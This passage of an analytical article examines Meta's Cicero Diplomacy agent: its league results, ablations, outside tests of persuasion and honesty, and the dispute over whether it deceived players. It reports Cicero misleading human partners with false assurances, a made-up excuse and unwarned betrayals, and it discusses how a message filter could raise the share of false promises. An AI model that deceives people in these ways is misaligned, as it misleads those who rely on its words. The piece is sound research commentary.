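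However, *GUI-Libra* (2026), which trains agents to operate graphical interfaces, reports that removing the penalty sharply reduced the variety of the agent's behavior and made its scores on recorded tasks less predictive of its success on live ones.

These systems mostly earn reward for correct answers or completed tasks, where odd wording may do little harm, but a Diplomacy player's partner has to understand every message. Cicero's approach helps with this because the rejection rates limit how far its messages can move from human ones, however well training goes. However, the dialogue model could not learn from success. If a better way of proposing an alliance was very rare in the human messages, Cicero would hardly ever produce it, even by discarding half or 90% of the candidates.

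### Long conversations and false messages

These limits apply to one message in a given context, but the distances add up over a conversation. At 0.75 nats per message, the limit for the 128 messages of an average game is 96 nats, which rules out very little. A filter that slightly favors one kind of message each time could, over a whole game, produce a conversation that no person would have had.

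Each message also becomes part of the context for the next, so one odd message makes another more likely. The filter might still move the next message by only 0.75 nats, but it would start from model output that had already drifted from human conversation. This drift could happen even with no filter and no reward.

KL divergence also doesn't measure honesty. The human messages contain many lies, and "I'll support you into Bohemia" is just as human whether or not the player then orders the support. If 5% of the candidate messages in some situation were false promises, a filter that passed 47% of candidates could raise that share to 10.6% without moving the language by more than 0.75 nats.

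## Meta's own tests: league games and removal of parts

Human-like messages would not necessarily win Cicero allies, so Meta tested it with people by entering it in an online league on webDiplomacy.net. Cicero played 40 games there between 19 August and 13 October 2022, facing 82 opponents and sending 5,277 messages in 72 hours of play. Meta also ran several thousand simulated games, mostly to see how Cicero did with one of its parts removed.

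### The league result

The league played "blitz" Diplomacy, with five minutes of negotiation per turn, so that a game took no more than two hours. Cicero averaged 25.8% of the score and its opponents averaged 12.4%, which Meta correctly presented as more than double the human players' average. The opponents' average follows from Cicero's, because the seven shares in a game always total 100% and the other six players must average (100 − 25.8)/6, or 12.4%. The even share of 14.3% is a better benchmark, and Cicero scored 1.8 times that.

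Bakhtin and colleagues give no margin of error for the 25.8%, but their simulated games allow a rough estimate. In those games, Cicero's score had a standard deviation of about 28 percentage points. If league scores varied as much, the average over 40 games has a standard error of about 4.5 points, which puts Cicero about 2.6 standard errors above an even share. It was very probably better than the average league player, but its exact place in the ranking is uncertain.

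The ranking also depends on how many games a player had to play to be included. The middle row of this table, the basis for "top 10%", comes from counting players in the published list of scores.

| Players included | Cicero's rank |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 10th of 83 |
| More than one game | 4th of 46 |
| Five or more games | 2nd of 19 |

Six of the nine people ahead of Cicero in the first row had played only one game, and one good game is enough for a high average. Among players with five or more games, only one did better than Cicero, averaging 35.1% over 11 games, and that lead could easily be luck. The next-best player in that group averaged 24.5% over six games.

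The list covers only games that included Cicero, so each person's average comes from games against an unusually strong opponent, while Cicero never played against itself. This makes Cicero's rank look slightly better than it was.

Within the league, Cicero also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants. Players could enter up to six games and only their best three counted, which helped anyone who played often. Only six participants played five or more games.

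### What the format favored

The essay *On the Diplomacy AI* argues that Cicero's success depended heavily on the format. Five minutes is very little time for a person to plan a turn and talk to six others, and players like allies who explain their thinking in detail. People also tend to write short messages, or none, to a player they are about to attack, but Cicero kept writing, so its victims got less warning. The Conversation's *An AI named Cicero can beat humans in Diplomacy* likewise says that a computer has an unfair advantage because it can easily hold six conversations at once.

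This seems right, since a separate machine wrote to each opponent. But the essay's suggestion that time pressure hardly affected Cicero goes too far, because Cicero needed planning shortcuts to keep up.

Anonymity probably helped Cicero too, because the site hid usernames during games and players could not learn its habits from one game to the next. *On the Diplomacy AI* points out that people often punish a betrayal for the rest of the game, even when this hurts their own position, and that fear of this discourages attacks. According to the essay, Cicero rarely took revenge but still benefited from the fear because opponents assumed it was a person. The Conversation argues that opponents could also have exploited Cicero's honesty if they had known about it.

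The evidence about revenge is thin because the essay relies largely on a video of one game between a person and six bots. But it fits Cicero's design, because the value function did not account for broken promises.

The essay also describes the fixed end in 1908 as an advantage for Cicero, because people find it hard to ignore later turns that won't be scored. This advantage is less clear, because stopping early also removes late turns that depend on exact calculation, which computers are good at.

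Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that slower games would be harder for Cicero because people negotiate in more detail when they have time. They report no results from such games.

### What the players knew

WebDiplomacy tells its users that it takes part in AI research and that some game modes include AI players. But nobody told the people in these 40 games that they were playing against one. Bakhtin and colleagues say they wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as a human, and they expected players who knew about it to treat it differently. In Meta's earlier experiments without messages, some players said they had tried to identify the agent to attack it, though they often couldn't tell which player it was.

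Popular Science's *Meta’s new AI can use deceit to conquer a board game world* reports that the team knew Cicero wasn't ready for players who questioned it to find out whether it was a machine.

At the end of the study, Meta told all the participants that they had played with an AI, asked for their consent to publish their conversations with Cicero, and gave them a way to contact the researchers. By then, two people had each played 11 games with Cicero.

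No message during the games indicated that a player thought Cicero was a machine. In a chat after one game, a player mentioned suspecting that one of Cicero's accounts was a bot, but other players did not pursue this. Cicero made mistakes that might have revealed it was a machine. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that players did not comment on them because time was short and because people sometimes make similar mistakes.

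So Cicero raised very little suspicion among people who had no reason to look for a machine. This is weaker evidence that its messages were indistinguishable from a person's, because a player with five minutes to arrange an attack might have had doubts and not mentioned them. When Wongkamjan and colleagues later told players that a bot was present, the players became fairly good at spotting it.

### Did talking improve coordination?

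Bakhtin and colleagues also counted how often players in the league games supported each other's units. They treated support for another player's move as coordinated if that player made the move, and each player's count included support both given and received.

For comparison, the team recorded the orders Cicero would have given at the start of each turn, before any player had sent a message. They also calculated the orders that Diplodocus-High, a leading agent for Diplomacy without messages, would have given in the same positions. The numbers are averages per game.

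| Orders | Supports given to other players | Supports that affected the outcome | Coordinated supports of moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero, after talking | 6.9 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| Cicero, before talking | 5.8 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Diplodocus-High | 7.4 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Human players | 6.9 | 1.7 | 3.5 |

Over 40 games, Cicero made 104 coordinated supports, about a quarter more than the 83 in the orders it planned before talking. People still coordinated about 35% more often than Cicero.

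The comparison probably understates the effect of conversation, because it changes only Cicero's orders and keeps the ones that other players gave after talking. If Cicero planned an attack from the start and persuaded Germany to support it, Germany's support matches Cicero's move in both the first and second rows, so the persuasion doesn't add to the difference between them. The gain from 2.1 to 2.6 must come from Cicero adjusting its orders to what it had discussed. Its plans at the start of a turn could also draw on conversations from earlier turns.

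Cicero scored about twice as much as the people in these games while coordinating less than they did. It probably had more units on average, and so more opportunities for support. Its advantage seems to have come mainly from choosing better moves, and less from working closely with allies.

### Removing parts in simulated games

To find out what each part of Cicero contributed, the team ran ablations, tests with one part removed or replaced. In each test, one altered agent played 280 games against six identical opponents, 40 as each of the seven countries. The opponents were either full copies of Cicero or imitation agents, which copied the moves and messages of highly rated human players without planning. Running six Ciceros took a lot of computing power, so the team tested fewer versions against them.

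The standard Cicero in these games sent fewer messages than the league version. In the league, Cicero wrote after 15 seconds no matter how long a wait the scheduler predicted, which produced about four times as many messages. The team switched this rule off for the ablations to make the comparison with the imitation agent fairer, and switched it back on for the versions marked "talkative".

The table gives average scores in percent, with margins that appear to be standard errors. An agent playing six copies of itself gets an even share by definition.

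| Agent | Against six imitation agents | Against six Ciceros |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero | 32.0 ± 1.7 | 14.3 |
| Without intents or any filters | 35.5 ± 1.8 | 14.5 ± 1.1 |
| Without nonsense filters | 35.8 ± 1.8 | – |
| Sends no messages | 13.7 ± 1.2 | – |
| Neither sends nor reads messages | 10.8 ± 1.1 | 10.5 ± 1.0 |
| Value function from human games only | 25.8 ± 1.5 | 8.2 ± 0.8 |
| Talkative | 50.4 ± 1.9 | 15.7 ± 1.2 |
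| Talkative, without intents or filters | 52.0 ± 1.9 | – |
| Imitation agent | 14.3 | 4.5 ± 0.5 |
| Imitation agent, sends no messages | 1.1 ± 0.3 | – |
| Imitation agent, talkative | 23.6 ± 1.6 | 4.8 ± 0.5 |
| Diplodocus-High | 11.3 ± 1.0 | – |

The clearest result came from replacing the value function trained through self-play with one trained only on human games. Cicero's score fell by about six percentage points against both kinds of opponent, which was more than 40% of its score against six Ciceros. Planning as a whole mattered even more, since an imitation agent scored only 4.5% against six Ciceros.

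Nothing in the table suggests that removing intents and filters hurt Cicero's scores. Against imitation agents, Cicero scored about 3.5 points more without them, but that increase is only about 1.4 standard errors, so it may be due to chance.

### Opponents that rewarded quantity

Bakhtin and colleagues respond that the imitation agents were a poor test of message quality. Against them, an agent's score was almost perfectly correlated with the number of messages it sent. Removing the filters let more messages through, which would explain the higher scores. They argue that people who exchange many friendly messages usually treat each other well, and that the imitation agents had learned this correlation but not its cause. An agent could therefore gain their cooperation just by writing a lot.

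Other rows of the table support this. The imitation agent's score rose from 14.3% to 23.6% when it sent more messages, although it chose its moves and wrote its messages in the same way. Diplodocus-High, a very strong player that never sends messages, got less than an even share.

Russia's false thank-you changed the imitation network's prediction for England, so what a message proposes can matter to imitation agents. They probably react to proposals but do not treat a partner worse for sending confused or untrue messages.

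Talking more had little effect on copies of Cicero, and removing the intents and filters had no effect that the team could measure. The copies may therefore be no better as judges of the messages, even though their planners discount suggestions that are not in their interest. The result still limits how much the intents and filters could have contributed in games among Ciceros. Sending and reading messages added 3.8 points in total in those games, the difference between 14.3% and 10.5%, and the test would probably have detected a drop of more than about two points from removing the intents and filters.

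Cicero had no mechanism for becoming less cooperative when a partner wrote nonsense. Wongkamjan and colleagues later ran 180 games, each among seven copies of Cicero, only three of which could send messages. Messages about moves were worth just 0.2 supply centers more than random messages from old games, a difference well within the margin of error. Games against opponents that respond so similarly to sensible and random messages can't show whether a nonsense filter is useful.

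The team's reply is therefore convincing, but it also applies to the results that favor Cicero's dialogue. Cicero's score fell from 32.0% to 13.7% when it stopped writing messages and rose to 50.4% when it wrote more. Both changes mostly reflect how easily messages persuaded the imitation agents, so they are weak evidence of how people would respond. Meta's researchers had run into the same problem in the game of books, hats and balls.

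### The test that nobody ran

No published test removed the intents or the filters in games against people, so nobody has measured how much they contributed to Cicero's 25.8% average score in the league. The evidence that they helped comes from expert ratings of individual messages and the reasonable assumption that people stop cooperating with a partner who writes nonsense. Wongkamjan and colleagues consider it unclear whether Cicero's league success came from its language or its strategy.

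Bakhtin and colleagues say that running many more tests with people would have been impractical, which is certainly true for small effects. If scores have a standard deviation of 28 points across games, a test needs about 500 games per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference, and the league produced only 40 games in eight weeks. But if people had turned against an unfiltered Cicero and its score had dropped by 15 points, fewer than 60 games per version would probably have been enough to detect the drop.

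## Independent tests of honesty, persuasion and passing as human

Meta released Cicero's code and let outside researchers apply for the trained models, so other groups could run tests that Meta's team had not. Wongkamjan and colleagues suspected that Cicero won through its moves and that its messages contributed little. They ran one experiment among copies of Cicero and another with people who knew a bot was playing.

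### Copies of Cicero with sensible or random messages

In the 180 games among copies of Cicero, only three randomly chosen players could send messages. The games were split into three sets of 60. In the first, the three players wrote as Cicero normally does. In the second, a program let through only messages about moves. In the third, the program sent random messages from old games, matched for sender, recipient and year, so they read like Diplomacy messages but had nothing to do with the position.

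Wongkamjan and colleagues then estimated how the country and the kind of message affected a player's final number of supply centers. The copies that could discuss only moves did best, gaining 0.2 centers over random messages, but the 95% interval was -0.5 to 0.9. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centers, with an interval of 2.0 to 3.6.

This is weaker evidence against Cicero's messages than the comparison with France suggests. Seven players share 34 centers, an average of 4.9 each, and the experiment cannot rule out a gain of 0.9 centers, which is almost a fifth of that average. If the silent copies did not read messages either, only 3 of the 21 pairs of players could talk to each other, so even good messages could achieve little.

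### Games with people who knew

For the other experiment, Wongkamjan and colleagues recruited players from Diplomacy forums and paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours. Each of the 24 games had two to four human players, and copies of Cicero took the remaining seats. In total, people filled 69 seats and Cicero filled 99.

Before each round of negotiation, players entered the orders they would give if nobody talked. They marked every message they sent as true, false or neutral, and every message they received as true or false. They also guessed which opponents were machines.

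A copy of Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. Cicero held 59% of the seats, so it would have won about 14 games if everyone had played equally well. In that case, the chance of 20 or more wins would have been about 1%, so Cicero was very probably the stronger player. It won from one in five of its seats, compared with one in 17 for people.

Cicero's lead over people varied widely by country. When playing Austria, Cicero finished with an average of 7.9 centers and people with 1.0, but for Italy the averages were 4.1 and 3.9. These averages come from few games, since people played France 14 times and England only five.

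Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero's strategy is superhuman. However, most games had at least as many copies of Cicero as people, and the copies may cooperate more easily with one another because they share habits. The result confirms that Cicero plays well, but it doesn't measure how one Cicero would do against six people who knew it was playing.

### Recognizing the machine

Wongkamjan and colleagues scored the players' guesses with the F-score,

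$$F = \frac{2PR}{P + R},$$

where $P$ (precision) is the share of players named as Cicero who really were Cicero, and $R$ (recall) is the share of all the Ciceros that people named. The average score was 0.58 after the first turn and 0.81 at the end of the game. People who had never played against Cicero before reached 0.77. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero can no longer pass as human once people know that such agents exist.

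These scores are less impressive than they look, because on average about four of a person's six opponents were copies of Cicero. Someone who called every opponent a machine would have had a precision of about two thirds and a recall of 1, for an F-score of 0.8. Someone who tossed a coin for each opponent would have scored 0.57. So the rise from 0.58 to 0.81 could mean that players learned to recognize Cicero, or that they ended up suspecting nearly everybody. Publishing precision and recall separately would have shown which happened.

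The players themselves were not very confident. In 42 survey responses, 29% agreed that they could identify all the AIs and 33% disagreed.

How people treated Cicero is better evidence that they could tell it apart from human players. They marked 273 of their messages to Cicero as lies, and 45 of their messages to each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues report these as 3.7% and 0.6%, but those are shares of all the messages people sent. People wrote to Cicero more than twice as often as to each other, so they marked 5.3% of their messages to Cicero as lies and 2.0% of their messages to people. That difference is still large, and it would be hard to explain if players had no idea which opponents were machines.

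Even so, these games don't show how reliably an alert player could have identified a single Cicero among five other people.

### Persuading people

To compare messages with moves, Wongkamjan and colleagues trained a program to extract the orders that a message mentions. They count a suggestion $m$ to player $j$ as persuasive if

$$m \in F_j \quad \text{and} \quad m \notin I_j,$$

where $I_j$ is the set of orders that the player entered before talking and $F_j$ is the set they finally played. For Cicero, $I_j$ came from its planner. A commitment $m$ by player $i$ counts as broken if $m \notin F_i$, and agreeing to somebody else's proposal counts as making a commitment.

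| Sender and recipient | Messages | Attempts at persuasion that succeeded | Broken commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to people | 6,960 | 10.9% | 53 (0.76%) |
| People to Cicero | 5,151 | 8.6% | 63 (1.2%) |
| People to people | 2,276 | 21.1% | 35 (1.5%) |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 7.0% | 77 (0.58%) |

People and Cicero each tried to persuade in about 8% of their messages. People's attempts succeeded with other people almost twice as often as Cicero's did. The gap is probably too large to be chance. The detector was fairly good at identifying persuasion, with a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.72.

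The comparison still doesn't isolate the quality of Cicero's arguments. Players knew that some opponents were machines, so they may have refused requests from Cicero that they would have accepted from a person. Cicero also chose its requests partly from moves that the recipient was already likely to make. If the recipient had entered such a move before talking, the request could not count as a success.

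Cicero partly made up for its lower success rate by writing more. Judging by the published figures, it sent each human opponent about 26 messages per game, while people sent each other about 16. That works out to roughly 0.22 successful persuasions per opponent per game for Cicero and 0.27 for people.

The survey results are consistent with the success rates. Players agreed in 29% of responses that they had been able to make plans with the AIs, and disagreed in 52%. For plans with other players in general, they agreed in 33% and disagreed in 31%.

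### Promises kept and promises believed

The detector used to count broken commitments made many mistakes when Wongkamjan and colleagues compared it with expert judgments on 4,792 messages. Cicero's lower rate of broken commitments is therefore weaker evidence of its honesty than it seems.

| | Detector found a broken commitment | Detector found none |
|---|---|---|
| Experts saw a lie | 20 | 8 |
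| Experts saw no lie | 19 | 4,745 |

The program's precision was 20/39, or 0.51, and its recall was 20/28, or 0.71. In one false alarm, Italy promised to retreat to Budapest if Turkey drove it out of Serbia. The program parsed this as a promise to move to Serbia and reported a broken commitment when Italy didn't move there.

Such errors do not necessarily favor Cicero. The detector wrongly flagged about 0.4% of sound messages. If that rate was the same for everyone, the corrected rates are about 0.5% for Cicero's messages to people, 1.2% for people's messages to Cicero and 1.6% for people's messages to each other. This correction widens the gap. The gap would shrink if the detector wrongly flagged people's messages more often than Cicero's, which is possible because they may phrase commitments differently.

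Counting broken commitments per message also makes a player who writes a lot look more honest. The detector found that Cicero broke 53 commitments to people and people broke 63 to Cicero. These counts cover the same pairs of players in the same games, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

Broken promises about moves are also only a small part of how people deceive each other in Diplomacy. In a sample of 1,611 messages, players marked 75 of their own as lies, but the experts recognized only three of them. People often lie about relationships, such as by agreeing to an alliance they don't want, and the detector could not check such statements. Cicero's low rate therefore shows only that it seldom contradicted a specific move it had announced.

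Jonathan May, one of the researchers, was much harsher in an interview with Lee (2024) in *Deception, Persuasion, and AI*, calling Cicero's messages "garbage" and "not reflective of what it's actually doing". This is hard to reconcile with a rate of fewer than one broken commitment per 100 messages, unless most messages were too vague to commit Cicero to anything. The study doesn't report how many messages contained a commitment.

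Players did not give Cicero credit for keeping its word, and marked 14.4% of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. But their suspicions were rarely right. Of the 162 messages from people that they marked as lies, the senders had marked only five as lies. Cicero's higher figure is better evidence that players distrusted it than that it lied. The figure may be higher because some messages were confused, because players knew that a machine was present, or both.

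### The accusation of deception

Meta had presented honesty as one of Cicero's strengths. Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had made its dialogue "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", and Meta's page about the agent listed a video called "Using honesty as a tactic". Mike Lewis said that Cicero never intentionally backstabs, but he qualified this by saying that "sometimes it changes its mind", which Rock Paper Shotgun's *Meta's new AI can beat human players at Diplomacy* also quotes.

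Park and colleagues examined the published game logs because the sentence about honesty sounded "suspiciously rosy and overconfident", as Peter Park later recalled. They called Cicero "an expert liar" in their paper, which was released as a preprint in 2023 and published in the journal *Patterns* in 2024. The paper was widely reported. In one report, *AI systems are already deceiving us*, Ahmed (2024) wrote that systems designed to be honest had developed "a troubling skill for deception".

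Park and colleagues base the charge on four main examples.

| Cicero's country | What Cicero told another player | What the logs or the team reported |
|---|---|---|
| France | It would defend England in the North Sea | It had discussed invading the North Sea with Germany, and then told Germany to go ahead |
| France | It agreed with England on a demilitarized zone | It soon proposed to Germany that they attack England |
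| Austria | It agreed with Russia not to attack | It attacked Russia |
| France | It had been on the phone with its girlfriend | Its servers had been down for ten minutes |

According to The Washington Times (2024), Meta responded that it had trained its models only to play Diplomacy, a game known for encouraging deceit. This response is relevant to whether the behavior would appear elsewhere, but in it Meta didn't dispute the examples or defend the description "largely honest".

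Andrew Goff, a member of the team, gave a fuller defense before Park and colleagues published. He told Vice that Cicero usually answered honestly when someone asked it a specific question, and that it performed better even if it openly announced its attacks. Neither statement came with figures, and the second fits poorly with the team's decision to filter out messages that revealed attacks.

Both sides are slightly inaccurate about Cicero. Meta trained only the intent model on a "truthful" subset of the data, but Park and colleagues write that it trained Cicero on that subset. In Meta's paper, Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledged that Cicero occasionally sent messages that contradicted its plans, but *We need to talk about Cicero* says that the paper mentioned no misbehavior at all.

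### What a change of plan explains

The demilitarized zone is the simplest case to test against Cicero's design. If Cicero, playing France, planned to keep all French units out of the zone when it agreed to it, that message was accurate. If it switched to an attack when it planned again, its proposal to Germany expressed the new plan. Each message could therefore have matched the plan behind it.

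If Cicero changed its plan only after making the agreement, the agreement was sincere when made, but England would have gone on relying on it. An honest message to England would then have revealed the attack, and Cicero's value filter tended to discard such messages. So a change of plan can explain how England came to have a false belief, but the filter may have helped to maintain that belief.

The forum post uses two people looking for a flat to show why silence matters. One signs a lease elsewhere but lets a friend go on believing they will live together. The other really means to share with a friend, then gets a job in another town and tells the friend at once. Most people would call only the first deceptive. The post also criticizes Park and colleagues for requiring an honest commitment to be kept whatever happens, because by that standard the second person would be dishonest too. This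 objection seems fair, but it does little to defend Cicero when the other player got no warning.

In the North Sea case, Cicero's last and most incriminating message told Germany to move in and added that England thought it had French support. The message is weak evidence of premeditation, even though a human player who wrote it would clearly be exploiting England's mistake. Cicero planned only orders, and its dialogue model had the conversation with England in its input and had learned from many human betrayals what a player might tell an accomplice at such a moment. The message does show that the text available to Cicero made England's mistake plain, and that nothing in the system prompted Cicero to correct it.

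Replanning cannot fully explain the agreement with Russia, because a promise not to attack normally covers several turns and Cicero's planner chose orders only for the current one. If the promise was about later turns, Cicero had no plan for those turns that it could have changed. Lewis's claim that all of Cicero's messages matched its current plans can therefore hold at most for the current turn.

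When Russia asked why Cicero had attacked, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to take some easy gains in Turkey and then attack Austria. The planner may have predicted this, but the dialogue model received only orders, not the planner's reasons for choosing them. It wrote an explanation that a person might have given, which could have been correct only by luck.

Cicero's excuse about a girlfriend had nothing to do with orders. Park and colleagues interpret it as an attempt to win the game by building trust. This is unlikely, since the value function didn't account for trust. A simpler explanation is that Cicero was imitating people, who often give excuses like this when they leave a game for ten minutes. Cicero's honesty by construction covered only planned moves, so it didn't prevent false statements about anything else.

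Part of the disagreement is about the word "deception". Park and colleagues define it as systematically causing false beliefs to achieve some aim other than telling the truth, and they count imitating text as such an aim. Under that definition, the excuse about the girlfriend could count as deception even if no strategy was behind it. But calling Cicero an expert liar that planned its betrayals in advance claims more than the definition requires, and the game logs don't establish it.

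The two sides' claims about frequency are easier to reconcile. If Cicero broke commitments in the league at the rate that Wongkamjan and colleagues later measured, its 5,277 messages would have included about 40 broken commitments, or one per game. At that rate, Meta could call Cicero largely honest while Park and colleagues could still find plenty of striking examples. Park and colleagues give no rate, so their statement that Cicero "systematically betrayed its allies" is hard to assess.

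A log of Cicero's plans could show how many of these commitments were sincere when it made them. Wongkamjan and colleagues recorded 2,632 sets of planned orders from Cicero, but they used them to measure persuasion. They do not report how many of the 53 commitments to people that Cicero broke had matched its plan when it made them.

Newer systems can deceive more deliberately than Cicero. Patel (2026), in *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, had current AI models play Blood on the Clocktower, a game in which a secret evil team must mislead everyone else. The models invented cover stories and coordinated them with their teammates. Cicero's planner never searched for a false story in this way. But the models were playing against each other in roles that required lying, so the games don't measure how well they would deceive people.

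### Detecting offers that are too good to be true

Cicero's value function turned out to be useful for detecting lies as well. In *Should I Trust You?*, Wongkamjan and some of the same colleagues used it to examine proposals. Suppose that Austria makes Italy an offer. Let $\hat a_I$ and $\hat a_A$ be the actions that the offer assigns to Italy and Austria, $a_I$ what Italy would otherwise do, and $a_A$ a betrayal by Austria. The method calculates three quantities:

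$$\text{bait} = u_I(\hat a_I, \hat a_A) - u_I(a_I, \hat a_A)$$

$$\text{switch} = u_I(\hat a_I, \hat a_A) - u_I(\hat a_I, a_A)$$

$$\text{edge} = u_A(\hat a_I, a_A) - u_A(a_I, a_A)$$

The bait is what Italy gains by accepting if Austria keeps its word. The switch is what Italy loses by accepting if Austria betrays it. The edge is how much more Austria gains from the betrayal because Italy accepted.

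In an example with invented numbers, Austria offers to support Italy into Bulgaria if Italy's army in Tyrolia helps with Bohemia instead of guarding Venice. Italy expects a score of 0.19 if both keep the bargain, 0.16 if it guards Venice anyway, and 0.11 if it accepts and Austria attacks Venice. The bait is therefore 0.03 (0.19 − 0.16) and the switch is 0.08 (0.19 − 0.11). Austria's attack is worth 0.21 if Venice is undefended and 0.15 if it is defended, so the edge is 0.06.

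A small neural network combined these values with the text of the message. Wongkamjan and colleagues tested it on 1,000 messages from games between people. The players had marked 80 of these messages as lies. The network flagged 20 messages, 19 of which were lies, for a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.24. With so few flagged messages, the true precision could be from about 0.75 to nearly 1.

Of the 61 lies the program missed, 41 contained no proposal that it could extract. Correcting the extracted proposals by hand raised the share of lies it caught only to 30%. The 8-billion-parameter language model Llama 3.1 caught 55% of the lies but flagged almost half of all messages. It was a small model even in 2024, so its result is weak evidence of what current models could do.

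The team also ran the detector on Meta's collection of over 40,000 games, which had no lie labels. It flagged 1.4% of the messages. Human reviewers compared the flagged offers with the orders played and agreed with the detector in 73% of cases. The team had no way to count the lies the detector missed.

The three quantities measure how tempting a betrayal would be, not whether the sender plans one. The only false alarm in the test on 1,000 messages was an offer from Germany to Russia, which Germany honored even though it could have gained by breaking its word.

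The edge is also close to what Cicero's own value filter calculated for each message. When Cicero planned an attack, that filter favored messages that left the victim exposed, the kind this detector was built to flag.

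## What the design gave up

Cicero's planner and dialogue model were connected only by lists of moves. This kept Cicero's messages human-like, but it also caused most of its limits, because the planner could not specify anything that a list of moves can't express.

### Plans that contain only moves

Moves were convenient as intents because the planner could score them and the team could use them to label millions of messages automatically. But Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that move-based intents gave Cicero little control over asking questions, explaining its actions or revealing information strategically. The planner also could not choose a tone or decide to warn one player about another.

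Cicero did ask questions and give reasons, because the people it imitated did. In one test game, Cicero played France, one of its builders played Turkey, and both wanted Tunis. When Turkey refused to give it up, Cicero suggested Serbia and Rome instead. Turkey called them impossible targets, so Cicero listed the moves that would bring Turkish fleets within reach of Rome, and Turkey agreed. Most of this argument was a list of moves, which the intent could have supplied. But Bakhtin and colleagues found that the dialogue model had little ability to explain the reasoning behind a complex set of actions.

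Questions show the problem most clearly, because their value comes from the answer. Suppose Cicero plays Austria and Italy is about to attack one of two Turkish regions. Austria can support either attack but doesn't know which Italy has chosen. It expects a score of 0.20 if its support matches Italy's move and 0.14 if it doesn't, so guessing is worth 0.17. An honest answer from Italy would raise this to 0.20, so the question is worth 0.03, or three percentage points of the total score.

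Cicero's value filter would have scored a question about the recipient's planned move at about zero, because it scored messages by how they changed the recipient's moves, and being asked about a move doesn't change it. If the dialogue model happened to ask, Cicero would plan again after the reply and benefit from it. But the planner had no way to calculate that asking would help.

The timing of messages had the same problem. A player planning a surprise attack may want to ask an ally for support just before the deadline, when the ally has no time to warn the victim. Cicero's scheduler imitated when people write and did not take the plan as input, so Cicero could not delay a request to keep an attack secret.

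### Keeping a promise at a small loss

Cicero judged its messages by their effect on the current turn's moves. Bakhtin and colleagues say that it did not model how its messages might affect relationships over the rest of the game. This made training practical, since the value function could learn from games without conversation, but it also meant that Cicero placed no separate value on trust.

For example, suppose Cicero plays Austria and has promised to use its army in Serbia to support Italy's attack on Bulgaria. The same army could take Rumania instead. Breaking the promise gains 0.015 now, but Italy will be much less likely to help Austria later, and that help is worth 0.05. All the numbers are invented.

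| | Keep the promise | Break it |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score without Italy's later help | 0.150 | 0.165 |
| Actual probability that Italy helps later | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Actual expected score | 0.190 | 0.175 |
| Probability of help implied by the value function | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected score as Cicero calculates it | 0.175 | 0.190 |

Keeping the promise is really better by 0.015, but Cicero's calculation makes breaking it look better by the same amount. The planner looks one turn ahead and then relies on the value function:

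$$Q(a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid a)\, V(s').$$

Here $s'$ is the position after the turn, including recent orders. The promise is not part of $s'$, so $V$ gives the position the same value whether or not Austria broke its word to reach it.

The planner also gave a small bonus to moves that fit the conversation, but the bonus of 0.009 in the earlier promise example would not change the decision. Cicero would keep the promise only if the anchor policy made keeping it about 150 times as likely as breaking it.

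The value function might still capture part of the gain by accident. Its inputs include the previous turn's orders, and in human games two players who have just supported each other probably tend to continue, so Serbia's support order could raise its estimate of Italy's future help. With the bonus of 0.009, Cicero would keep the promise if the value function's estimate of the probability of help were at least 0.12 higher after support than after the move to Rumania. That is a fifth of the actual difference of 0.60.

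The value function can account for help that shows up in the orders, but not for broken promises as such. If an Austrian army moves from Serbia to Rumania, the record is the same whether or not Austria had promised Rumania to Italy, so the value function would predict the same goodwill from Italy in both cases.

Cicero could react to a grudge once it existed. If Italy wrote an angry message, the anchor policy would assign a higher probability to an Italian attack, and Cicero would defend itself. But it didn't take the likely anger into account when deciding whether to break the promise. It had equally little reason to weaken its own position to punish a betrayal, since the benefit of deterring the next one would also come later.

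The error should matter most early in the game. Cicero's league games had up to 16 turns with negotiation, so a betrayal in the first year could affect many later turns. On the last turn, looking one turn ahead is enough because there is no future trust to lose.

### No planned bluffing

Cicero based its messages on the action it currently intended to play, so it could not deliberately choose a false plan to mislead another player. Whether this was a handicap depends on what else the planner could do.

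Honesty can be a handicap in Diplomacy because the game allows lying, and a surprise attack works better if the victim expects something else. In the earlier example of an Austrian attack on Venice, Austria expected a score of 0.160 if its message gave the attack away and 0.185 if it asked about Turkey instead. Suppose that a false promise to march elsewhere would lower the probability that Italy defends Venice from 0.3 to 0.1. Austria's expected score would then be 0.195. In this example, avoiding the leak gains 0.025 and lying gains another 0.010, so a player can get most of the benefit without lying.

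Honesty also had practical advantages. Bakhtin and colleagues had the planner produce a single intended action so that Cicero's messages would match its moves. Cicero could then describe the same move to everyone whose support it needed. A planner that chose lies by their predicted effect might also have picked ones that worked in its prediction model but not on real players.

Another argument for the rule against planned lies is that the planner could not account for the value of trust. It would have counted what a successful lie gained this turn but not the harm the lie did later, so it would probably have lied far too often. The rule partly made up for this. A planner that did account for trust could have lied rarely and at the right moments, so the rule might be a real handicap for it. Meta published no results for a version of Cicero that bluffed, so how much the rule actually hurt Cicero's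 play is unknown.

There is also a safety argument against a planner that searches for the most effective false statement. Bakhtin and colleagues warn that an agent might learn to manipulate the people it talks to, and that someone could use similar technology to defraud them. Such a planner would be much closer to that misuse.

### The limit set by human messages

Cicero could propose better moves than most people would because its planner chose them, but it had no comparable way to find better wording. Setting the skill rating to 5 and adding expert-written openings moved its style closer to that of good players, though the dialogue model still wrote what such players might plausibly write.

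Suppose the dialogue model would write a particular, very persuasive alliance proposal once in 1,000 attempts. The chance that it appears among eight candidates is about 0.8%. Cicero would need almost 700 candidates for an even chance of generating it at least once, and would then have to recognize it. Reward training can make such a rare tactic common.

In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) argue that Cicero's use of intents keeps the reward-trained part from directly controlling the messages, "potentially limiting improvements in message quality". They also point out that Cicero's method needs a large collection of human games, which isn't available for many tasks.

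### Training messages on reward since 2022

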